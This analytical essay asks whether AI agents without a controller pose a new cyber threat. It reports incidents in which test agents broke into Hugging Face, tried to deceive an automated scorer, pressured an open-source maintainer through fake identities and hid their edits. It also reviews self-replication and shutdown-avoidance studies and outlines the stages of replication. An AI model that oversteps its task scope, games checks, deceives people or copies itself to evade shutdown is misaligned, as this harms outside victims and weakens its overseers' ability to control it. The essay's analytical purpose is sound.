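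The incident is reasonable support for premise 1, though Sabin points out that the agents were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous output) turned off. It supports the other two premises much less, because the agents never had to find or pay for their own computing power. Faster progress might let a later swarm do so, but Amodei doesn't explain how in the passage, and he gives no calculation there for the 6 to 12 months or the damage figure.

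Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that an AI swarm has "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". He said an ordinary botnet costs its operator little once the devices are infected, while a swarm depends either on a company that can cut off its model or on somebody who supplies the computing power for an open model.

It is also unclear what taking over the internet would mean. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify considers a literal takeover nearly impossible because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. But large damage doesn't require a takeover. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that swarms could do many billions of dollars of damage today by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. If he is right, Amodei's damage figure is easier to defend than the takeover, and the botnet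 may not need to be persistent to cause that much damage, since even a week-long attack could be ruinously expensive.

A month after the essay, Anthropic published experiments on how a model might run on hijacked household devices and so escape the constraint Lee describes. *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (Geo News, 2026) presents the experiments as an expansion of Amodei's warning. It also quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found the paper interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Others accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to win rules that would protect it from smaller rivals. These accusations are a reason to want independent checks, but they don't make any of the premises false. Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's largest rival, publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry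 should slow down, though that doesn't necessarily mean he agrees with the forecast.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

"Distinct threat" can mean two things. In the weak sense, agents are a new cause of familiar harms, such as break-ins, stolen data and broken services. In the strong sense, an agent could become a new actor that keeps acquiring resources and doing damage for months or years, like a criminal gang but with no members to arrest.

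| | Weak conclusion: a new cause | Strong conclusion: a new, lasting actor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents do harm that nobody ordered | Needed | Needed unless a person builds the agent to do harm |
| An agent can keep itself running without a sponsor | Not needed | Needed |
| Measures against human criminals don't stop it | Not needed | Needed |
| The resulting gap in defences | Before the harm: no criminal whom threats could deter | After the harm: also nobody to arrest or cut off |

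The weak conclusion follows from premise 1 alone. An agent that breaks into a stranger's system during a lawful job has caused harm that no criminal intended, even if its owner shuts it down a minute later. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly distinguish misuse, where people use AI for harm, from misalignment, where the system produces harm despite good intentions. They sort risks this way to find out where to intervene. One can try to catch or deter a person who misuses an agent, but when an agent acts outside its scope, the user may have done nothing wrong, and the useful changes are to the model, its permissions and its containment. This practical difference doesn't depend on any agent surviving by itself.

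The strong conclusion rests mainly on premises 2 and 3 and does not require premise 1. A person might build a self-copying agent for theft, release it and then lose the ability to recall it. The harm would have begun as human-directed misuse, since the agent would be doing roughly what its maker wanted, but the agent could still become a lasting actor. The 2023 definition of ARA allows for this case because it does not depend on how the weights got out. Better-behaved models would therefore not remove the whole risk, since people can fine-tune the good behaviour out of an open-weight model.

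People often use evidence for the weak conclusion to support the strong one. The Hugging Face attack is a good example of harm that nobody ordered, but people cite it as a preview of an agent that nobody can stop. Many more incidents of the same kind would strengthen premise 1 but add little support for premise 3.

Neither conclusion establishes how large the threat is. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told the news agency AFP that the biggest current danger is people using AI to improve their hacking (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets*, 2026). He could be right even if both conclusions are true, because a distinct threat can still be the smaller one. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Geo News that the likelihood of AI models spreading by themselves is unknown,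 "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

### What the Morris worm shows about the inference

Even if all three premises are true, they may not establish the gap in defences. The Morris worm of 1988 came close to satisfying all of them. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on 2 November, and it spread to perhaps 6,000 computers by exploiting flaws in common network programs and guessing passwords. By his account, he did not mean to disable any of them. But the worm kept reinstalling itself on infected machines until many were too slow to use, so nobody had ordered the worst of the damage. It ran on other people's hardware and needed no money, and Morris could not recall it. A friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the clogged network delayed them. A jury convicted Morris in 1990, long after the outbreak was over.

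The worm ran unsupervised, which was not new even then, but that was not enough to make it last. Programmers took it apart, worked out how it got in and distributed repairs, and within days administrators had cleared most of the affected machines.

The inference fails here because premise 3 lists only measures that work on people or on the things they rent. Defenders can also repair the flaw, block the traffic and wipe the infected machine, even when there is no operator to arrest. The lack of a controller leaves a gap in defences only if these measures fail as well.

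Defences such as changing a default password work well against a fixed program. Mirai, malware from 2016, built a huge botnet out of cameras and home routers by trying default passwords. Its early version had a list of 64 combinations, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese column on Amodei's forecast. Owners who changed their password to one that wasn't on the list blocked that route, because that version could not generate new guesses.

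People who accept the strong conclusion reply that an agent could think of one. Anthropic warns that replicating models, unlike other malware, could figure out unfamiliar devices by themselves (Gupta, 2026, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns*). An agent that found the default password changed might identify the device's model, look up its known flaws, write code to exploit one and, if that failed, try the owner's other devices. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Geo News that he was troubled by the possibility of a worm that can improvise.

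The strong conclusion therefore also needs the premise that an agent can find new methods about as fast as defenders close off the old ones. The last item in the definition of ARA, recognising a failing strategy and adopting another, is a version of this premise. Accounts of the danger that mention only copying omit it, but a system that could copy itself without changing its methods would be the same kind of threat as the Morris worm, on a much larger scale.

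The first of two good objections to the reply is that botnets already adapt, because their operators write new attacks when defenders block old ones. An agent would combine this adaptability with the absence of an operator. That combination would distinguish it from both worms and botnets, but it would be a smaller novelty than if either feature were itself new.

The other objection is that an adaptable agent needs more computing power than a worm. A worm can be a tiny file that runs on nearly anything, while an agent has to bring a model with it or stay connected to one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* makes this point about Anthropic's experiments. GLM-5.2, which reliably managed the replication sequence, is far too big for cheap household devices. It ran on a separate server and set up a much smaller model on each simulated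 device, so it wasn't copying itself. Models small enough to fit on such devices couldn't reliably complete the sequence. So, at least for now, an agent intelligent enough to outlast a worm needs scarce hardware. The strong conclusion becomes more plausible as capable models get smaller, and it probably depends on this more than on any other development.

Premise 3 also overstates how well arrest and deterrence work against human criminals. Nobody expected the police to arrest the members of GTG-1002, the group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state, and many fraudsters work from countries that won't extradite them. An uncontrolled agent would be only somewhat harder to stop than these people. A government can still put pressure on another government, and a gang may give up when it runs out of money or attracts too much attention, but an uncontrolled agent would have nobody behind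 it to negotiate with.

### Kind and degree

The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that AI has created a new kind of danger. Hackers already hijack refrigerators and other appliances to mine bitcoin and steal passwords, he told Scripps News. "It's not a new risk with AI," he said, but AI can do it "at unprecedented speed and scale". Sabin found similar agreement among security experts that AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more capable without reinventing the tactics that defenders know.

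*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, says that "this is going to change everything". That could be true even if agents without a controller differ from human-directed misuse only in degree. A difference of degree can call for a different response when a defence works only up to some limit, so the existing response may not be enough.

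The growth of a self-copying program has such a limit. Suppose each copy produces $b$ new copies a day on average, and defenders remove a fraction $d$ of the copies each day. Starting from $N_0$ copies, the number after $t$ days is roughly

$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{(b-d)t}.$$

If $b = 0.14$, the number of copies doubles about every five days when nobody interferes. If defenders remove 10 percent a day, 100 copies become about 3,700 in three months. If they remove 18 percent a day, about three copies are left. Defenders do the same familiar work in both cases, but a less than twofold difference in their speed determines whether the outbreak grows or dies out. These numbers are illustrative, and a real outbreak would not have constant rates. An agent that changed its methods could push the removal rate back down each time defenders raised it, whereas a fixed worm becomes easier to remove as people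 learn about it.

A similar limit applies to repairs. If defenders need a week to close a flaw and the attacker needs a month to find another, the attacker is locked out most of the time. If the attacker needs only a day, it is never locked out for long, even though each break-in may be ordinary. A worm whose code doesn't change never finds another flaw, and a botnet's operator finds one at human speed. By this measure, a worm and an agent differ only in how long they take to find a new flaw, although the difference looks like one of kind.

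The speed that would be new is how quickly an agent can replace a method that has stopped working, not how quickly it spreads. Scripps News reports that the AI worm Anthropic has in mind would probably spread slowly, with infections doubling over days rather than minutes. Ordinary worms have spread much faster. The experiments provide less evidence about how quickly agents adapt. In one Anthropic test, copies that inherited notes from earlier attempts succeeded more often, up to 84 percent of the time compared with 45 percent in the first generation. But the researchers had left the target devices without passwords, and nobody was trying to keep the copies out.

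Schneier's second objection is to premise 3. He told Scripps News that an AI system is equipment that runs on electricity, so "turn the power off and it goes away". This is true of any single machine, so no software is unstoppable in principle, and it is a sufficient answer for an agent in its developer's own data centre. It is less helpful when the machines belong to two million households, as they did with Kimwolf, a recent botnet made up mostly of cheap television boxes. No one has the authority to unplug them all, and most of the owners wouldn't know anything was wrong. But Kimwolf had human operators, so being spread over millions of homes doesn't distinguish an agent from a botnet.

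Schneier's larger concern is that companies say a system "went rogue" to avoid responsibility for it. He wants them to be liable, as the makers of other products are. Liability suits the weak conclusion, in which a company built and ran the agent and could have contained it better. It is harder to apply to an agent that somebody built anonymously from downloaded weights, because someone would first have to identify the builder.

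## Whether agents cause harm that nobody ordered

The evidence that agents sometimes do harm nobody ordered comes mainly from tests that AI developers and a government institute ran in 2026. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July while taking a test. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) write in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* that the break-in looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group.

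### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests how well a model can attack software. Each agent received a program and a specific flaw in it, and had to use that flaw to obtain a secret code called the flag. The agents worked in separate sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from one another and the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The test also ran without the system prompts and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in those products.

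Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, 93 percent were among those 198.

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the safety research group Redwood Research, traced the attack to an agent's request for help (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). On 8 July, an agent whose task seemed impossible noticed that it could create folders in a shared store of software packages, and that other agents could read the folder names. It asked for ideas in a folder name. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

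The agents soon worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer without attacking anything. Their written reasoning implied, however, that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't actually read the records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

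Agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next morning, it used a malicious dataset to make a Hugging Face server disclose data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack.

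According to OpenAI, its models ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, downloaded four private code repositories and took some private data. They also used other people's property, including a customer's program on the cloud service Modal and a user's account at another company. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face also went to the police.

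Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer or its code, and 89 in task solutions or records of other agents' work. The AI classified about 60 percent as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 percent as mainly trying to find solutions or records. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more. The difference matters for repairing the test, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass it.

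OpenAI's instructions did not order the attack, even inadvertently. They told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Agents often acknowledged these instructions. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another reasoned that the attack was out of scope but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack.

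Objections of this kind rarely changed what the agents did. One agent declined to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen access. A third asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

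The agents tried to hide things, mostly from the imagined scorer and from automatic security checks. The investigators found only rare, weak reasoning about deceiving people. This makes the agents' conduct look less like a conspiracy against OpenAI, but the distinction would have mattered little to Hugging Face.

The investigation had serious limits, so its figures on motive are rough. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to review about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack, and say they can't rule out that it misled them. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained actions that agents had falsified as experiments. The break-in itself is much more certain, because Hugging Face recorded it independently before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

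### How long it went unnoticed

OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until nine days after they got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had seen related behaviour much earlier, according to its own chronology.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | Left each other notes in the package store during training, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this |
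| 26–27 June | Took administrator access to the store and scanned the internal network | Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI found the administrator access, made repairs and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out; OpenAI didn't notice |
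| 16–17 July | Continued to use the message board | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to the evidence; it stopped the tests |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The alert that finally led to the discovery concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The agents were unattended and took out-of-scope actions, but they were never uncontrolled, because OpenAI could have stopped them at any time if it had understood what they were doing.

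### How training and the harness contributed

About 95 percent of the participating agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI reviewed the training afterwards and found that it had sometimes rewarded the behaviour later seen in July. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no setting for the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs.

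In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than a hundredth of its original level when it ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products. This is encouraging for ordinary customers, if it holds up outside the company. It also means that the July figures can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in general. But if a model stays within bounds only in the right harness, that offers little protection against somebody who uses a different one.

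### The other incidents of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident about two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents from seven models had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' hacking filters. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

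Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of scope, compared with 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs and none of the 44 runs with other models. These counts don't establish rates for the models, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the public programming site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

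That agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

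AISI had never told the agents not to deceive people or use their internet access against outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no legitimate solution. Other agents went out of scope even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge legitimately, so the faulty prompt isn't the whole explanation.

It is also unclear from AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes on his weblog, whether the agent knew that its targets were real. If the model took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, the incident is weaker evidence that it would deceive real people, though the maintainer would have been just as badly deceived. At Hugging Face, by contrast, agents repeatedly described their target as a real company outside the test.

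Anthropic's three break-ins, which it disclosed at the end of July, also took place during tests of hacking ability, and the three organisations affected had not known about the tests. The news agency Anadolu reported that the tests were misconfigured, that the earliest dated from April, and that a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* later put the number of affected companies at four and reported that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in cybersecurity experiments.

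Meta disclosed a hacking incident of its own that summer. DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, an essay by a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, says that neither Anthropic nor Meta noticed its own incidents until OpenAI's became public, and that both have disclosed far less than OpenAI. The Google and Meta cases add to the number of developers affected, but they are weak evidence about why agents overreach, because the limited public record makes it hard to tell which safeguards were off or how much damage the agents did.

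The agents in OpenAI's September disclosures were doing data-collection tasks, not hacking tests. *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) quotes *New York Times* reporting that the tasks were fairly mundane and that the agents resorted to hacking techniques when they had trouble getting data from websites. They got into Australian and US government databases, and the Australian case involved the Medicare portal. This happened during training and evaluation, and Higgins infers from OpenAI's statements that nothing in the setup forbade it. OpenAI also reported that agents had sent research data to outside services, including, in 53 cases, images that ordinary users had uploaded.

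In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, Moody (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki in May and used it as a message board to get help with their tasks. They made some of their edits under a name that looked identical to the administrator's but contained a Cyrillic letter. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public in September.

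Overreach also occurs without any hacking task or commercial test. *Agents of Chaos* describes eleven cases involving agents with access to email and a command line. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners or used up resources without limit. One agent, which had no tool for deleting emails, disabled its whole email program to keep something confidential. These failures are clumsier than the attack on Hugging Face and closer to what an ordinary user might encounter.

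Nobody knows how common such actions are. Axios, as quoted by Higgins, reported that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some of these incidents came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Without the total number of runs, the figure can't be turned into a rate.

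### The objection that no agent was "rogue"

Several critics reject the description of these agents as "rogue". Higgins argues that the word implies an independent decision to do something forbidden, while OpenAI's agents pursued the tasks people had given them, by means nobody had ruled out. The computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent at Hugging Face hadn't really run amok. A law scholar in Homeland Security News Wire compares such agents to the military computer in the film *WarGames*, which pursues its fixed objective because nobody specified its limits.

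The critics share Schneier's view that the word protects the companies. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says basic engineering practices would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. In her view, talk of autonomy lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its models seem extremely powerful. Higgins quotes a commenter who calls the agents botnets, designed to scan for weaknesses and run by a large corporation that avoids the blame.

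The claim that nobody had ruled out the agents' methods is plausible for the data-collection tasks that Higgins mainly discusses and for AISI's test. But it is false for the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had specified which flaw to use, blocked direct internet access and repaired the package store after the earlier trouble. Higgins also suspects that OpenAI left hacking available to see whether the agents would try it. That is hard to reconcile with the July tests, where OpenAI wanted to measure something else and the break-in spoiled the measurement.

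The comparison with a botnet fails for a similar reason. A botnet steals passwords because its operator wants it to. OpenAI had no use for Hugging Face's private code, and its staff spent the following weeks cleaning up. Nobody chose the harmful act, which separates these cases from human-directed misuse, whether or not one calls them rogue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told The Record that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

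This difference changes what an investigator should look for. The operators behind GTG-1002 had a plan, so finding them would have revealed their goals and possible next targets. OpenAI's staff had no such plan, so investigators had to read the agents' transcripts instead.

In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the writer Cal Newport makes a broader version of the objection, pointing out that Tesla's driving software and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are extremely capable, yet nobody worries that they will abandon their assigned tasks for projects of their own. He is right that ability alone doesn't make a system overreach. But AlphaFold can only output protein structures, while an agent with a command line can attempt almost anything a computer user can. The comparison is a better argument for narrowing agents' permissions than for being unconcerned about existing agents.

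The objection is strongest on responsibility. OpenAI chose to run tens of thousands of persistent agents at once, with the filters off, on a test whose creators considered many of the tasks impossible. It had trained the model in a way that rewarded similar shortcuts. Its staff had traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym on 27 June and allowed the run to continue. OpenAI's knowledge of earlier overreach makes the later break-in much harder to excuse as unforeseeable, though it doesn't mean OpenAI ordered the break-in.

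The DT Next essay takes a position between the two sides, arguing that AI hasn't become sentient but is no longer simply a tool of the person using it. This position fits the record fairly well. It leaves the company fully answerable for what it built, and it explains why the company's intentions don't predict what its agents will do.

### Overreach is not an attempt to survive

The July agents went out of bounds to finish a task, rather than to keep themselves in existence. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that they never copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. Their weights kept running on OpenAI's computers while they attacked someone else's.

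Some of the agents gave up their own runs. The group needed agents willing to try experiments likely to crash them or ruin their tasks, so that it could learn how the scorer worked or whether a target would reset. Coordinators recruited agents with little computing budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One message authorised an experiment on condition that the agent accepted "permadeath". The agent believed it had already spoiled its chances of passing by seeing its flag, and it went ahead.

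Others hesitated, mostly because they still saw a chance of passing. One agent with a very large remaining budget reasoned at first that stopping early would forfeit its chance, and agreed only after concluding that its chance was probably near zero already. The agent that first proposed planting a device to report on the scorer removed its own device minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high. These agents were protecting their scores, and they valued continued running only as long as it could still help somebody pass.

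The group's project outlasted its members. The first organiser passed its notes to an agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed much of the later work. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store. OpenAI says the later agents used these to regain administrator access. An effort can therefore continue from agent to agent even if none of them tries to preserve itself, so defenders have to find what the agents left behind as well as stop those still running.

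### Why almost any goal might favour staying on

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect themselves even if nobody built them to. He thought systems with quite different goals would share this and certain other tendencies unless their designers counteracted them. His example was a robot built only to play chess. If the robot plans ahead, it can work out that it will win no games once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even without any fear of death. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it play better. Copies of itself on other machines would serve both purposes.

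Philosophers and AI researchers call such aims instrumental goals, because they serve some other goal. Alex Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified version of their reasoning, switching the agent off leads to one final outcome, while staying on keeps $n$ other outcomes within reach. Suppose that chance assigns a value to each outcome and favours none of them. The probability that the most valuable outcome requires the agent to be switched off is then

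$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

If an agent always picked the best available outcome and had 19 to choose from besides being shut off, 95 percent of possible goals would give it a reason to stay on.

The calculation depends on assumptions that may not hold for real agents. Training doesn't produce goals at random, and developers can reward a model for accepting shutdown. A model also doesn't search every possible plan for the best one. If its task is short, such as reserving a library book, an agent gains nothing by continuing to run once it has reserved the book. Resisting shutdown also takes effort and may provoke people into stopping the agent sooner.

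The philosopher Maarten Boudry uses chess to reach the opposite conclusion from Omohundro's. Boudry writes that a chess engine is single-minded about checkmate, but only within the game, and doesn't care if somebody turns it off just before the winning move. That is true of existing chess engines, which have no information about the off switch and no move that affects it. An agent with a command line can often find the process it runs in and the account that pays for it, so it is closer to Omohundro's robot in this respect. Boudry does allow that models, which learn from human writing in which people resist death, might imitate that resistance closely enough that the difference between imitation and real resistance wouldn't matter.

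The events at Hugging Face support the half of Omohundro's argument about acquiring resources. Agents gathered resources on a large scale because these might help them pass a test. Of the 100 agents that Wijk and colleagues classified, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, often without a clear idea of how these would help. The events give much less support to the half about self-preservation, since agents gave up their runs when doing so served the group. Omohundro could reply that his argument predicts this for agents whose goal no longer depends on their own survival. But then the argument doesn't predict self-preservation for every agent, and applying it requires knowing what an agent is trying to achieve and whether it must survive to achieve it.

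### Whether models copy themselves unprompted

Copying itself to another machine would be the clearest sign that an agent was trying to keep itself running. AISI has reported no case of a model replicating itself spontaneously in its tests. It also says that no agent in the July incident tried to break out of the sandbox separating it from the institute's other systems, even while one was deceiving strangers on the internet. This is useful evidence about the models and tasks that AISI used, but weaker evidence about agents that run for months or tasks in which an extra copy would help.

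Researchers have seen more copying when the situation encourages it. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in 2024 that two open-weight models could copy themselves and use copying to avoid shutdown. The experimenters had set up the threat of shutdown and given the models the means to copy themselves, so the result shows that a model can connect the two when given both, but it is much weaker evidence that models tend to do so.

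Boxuan Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to measure propensity more directly. They gave agents realistic jobs, such as spreading a changing workload over several copies of a model, and put them under operational pressure, which could include a threat of termination. Because some copying was a legitimate part of the work, they counted how often agents made more copies than the job required, and how many more. Over half of the 21 models tested exceeded the study's risk threshold when under pressure.

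That is a worrying proportion, but it depends on where the researchers set the threshold and how one interprets surplus copies. A cautious human administrator also adds spare capacity when a service might fail. An agent that starts six copies when four are enough has overstepped its instructions, but it is not necessarily trying to escape anyone's control, and its owner can delete all six. The study is better evidence that agents copy themselves too much when they are able to than that they seek out copying to survive.

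Overuse could still lead an agent to copy itself onto machines its owner doesn't know about. The July agents at Hugging Face had little reason to copy themselves, because OpenAI had already launched tens of thousands of them and was paying for the computing. An agent working alone on a task too large for it, with stolen credentials for somebody else's servers, might well conclude that more copies would help. It could then spread to those servers to finish its task, which is also why the July agents entered Hugging Face's network.

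## Whether a model can copy itself to new machines

An agent needs more than one copy command to spread to somebody else's servers. A model cannot normally read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out, so the agent has to copy the file that holds them, as it would any other file. The copy is exact, but it does nothing until a program runs it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts only a complete, working replica as self-replication, with the weights, the harness and the supporting software all on the new machine and no person supervising.

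One round of replication has five stages:

1. Find a machine that can run the model.
2. Gain access to it, by renting it, logging in or breaking in.
3. Move the weights and the harness there.
4. Start inference, so that the copy responds.
5. Repeat, with the copy doing the same to another machine.

Later studies have covered more of these stages than earlier ones, but all of them made some stages easy, usually the ones that would be hard outside a laboratory.

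### Copying to a machine the researchers supplied

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested whether 32 agents could copy themselves to a machine provided for them. Each agent ran on a different open-weight model, from families such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Each received a prompt with instructions to replicate itself as a new running instance and login details for a service that would allot it a target. The target was a container (a sealed-off software environment that behaves like a separate computer) with one GPU, the kind of chip that runs large models. The agents therefore did not have to find a machine, and could gain access by logging in with the details they were given.

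The agent itself had to work out which files it consisted of, transfer them, install the supporting software and start both the model and the harness. Pan and colleagues had deliberately left some necessary packages off the list of requirements, so an agent that only followed the list would fail. They counted a trial as a success if both programs ran in the container and answered a request. One successful agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, started with a vague three-step plan, added detail as it learned more about the machine, and finished after 32 rounds of its loop.

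Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two each succeeded in seven. An agent built on a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which is small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate, and three successes are compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 60 percent. More than eleven agents may be able to succeed, since an agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 35 percent chance of failing all ten trials.

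Models with greater general ability were more successful at copying themselves. Success correlated at 0.69 with a model's score on LiveBench, a public test of skills such as coding and reasoning, and no model that scored under 39 managed to copy itself. This suggests that developers would find the ability hard to withhold, because replication uses the same skills that customers want in agents, such as moving files, installing packages and recovering from error messages.

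OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested whether their own models could replicate shortly before and found little risk. Pan and colleagues think those tests didn't show all that the models could do. Before each action, their harness made the model write down what it had learned, what was still missing and its next three steps. They couldn't check this explanation, because the companies had not published enough about their harnesses. The companies had also set a different task, asking models to install a small model made by somebody else as one of several separate exercises, while Pan and colleagues asked for a working copy of the whole agent.

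In the main experiment, Pan and colleagues simply told the eleven models to replicate; they studied shutdown avoidance in a separate scenario. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) says that the models copied themselves in response to prompts like "prevent yourself from being killed", which makes the result sound more spontaneous than it was.

### Skills tested one at a time

Outside a laboratory, an agent has to obtain its own machine with a GPU. *RepliBench*, a set of tests by Black and colleagues at AISI, includes this step among its 65 tasks in 20 families. In one, the agent signs up for a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to get a set of weights out past security measures such as encryption. A third tests whether it can deploy copies of itself across a network and whether a copy can then do the same.

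AISI scored these skills separately. An agent that failed to rent a server was given one for the copying tasks, so no agent had to complete the whole process in one run. AISI reasoned that a model that can't do the individual tasks probably can't do the full process. Low scores are therefore reassuring, but high scores don't establish that a model could do all the tasks in a row.

AISI tested seven models for the first results in 2025. The best one passed the 50 percent mark in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest version of each task. The mark is lower than it sounds, because AISI counted a success if any one of ten attempts worked. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in ten is

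$$1-(1-p)^{10},$$

which exceeds one half as soon as $p$ is above about 6.7 percent. A model could fail a task more than nine times out of ten and still pass. That is a sensible standard for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but a generous one if the first failure sets off an alarm.

Some of the scores could also be too low, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they never started, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

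AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent. A model's chance of replicating would be lower than that, because it would have to use several skills in a row. At 60 percent each, four skills would all succeed only about 13 percent of the time. The models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to deploy copies and keep access to the new machines.

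AISI judged at the time that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try without being prompted. But the data end in the third quarter of 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since then.

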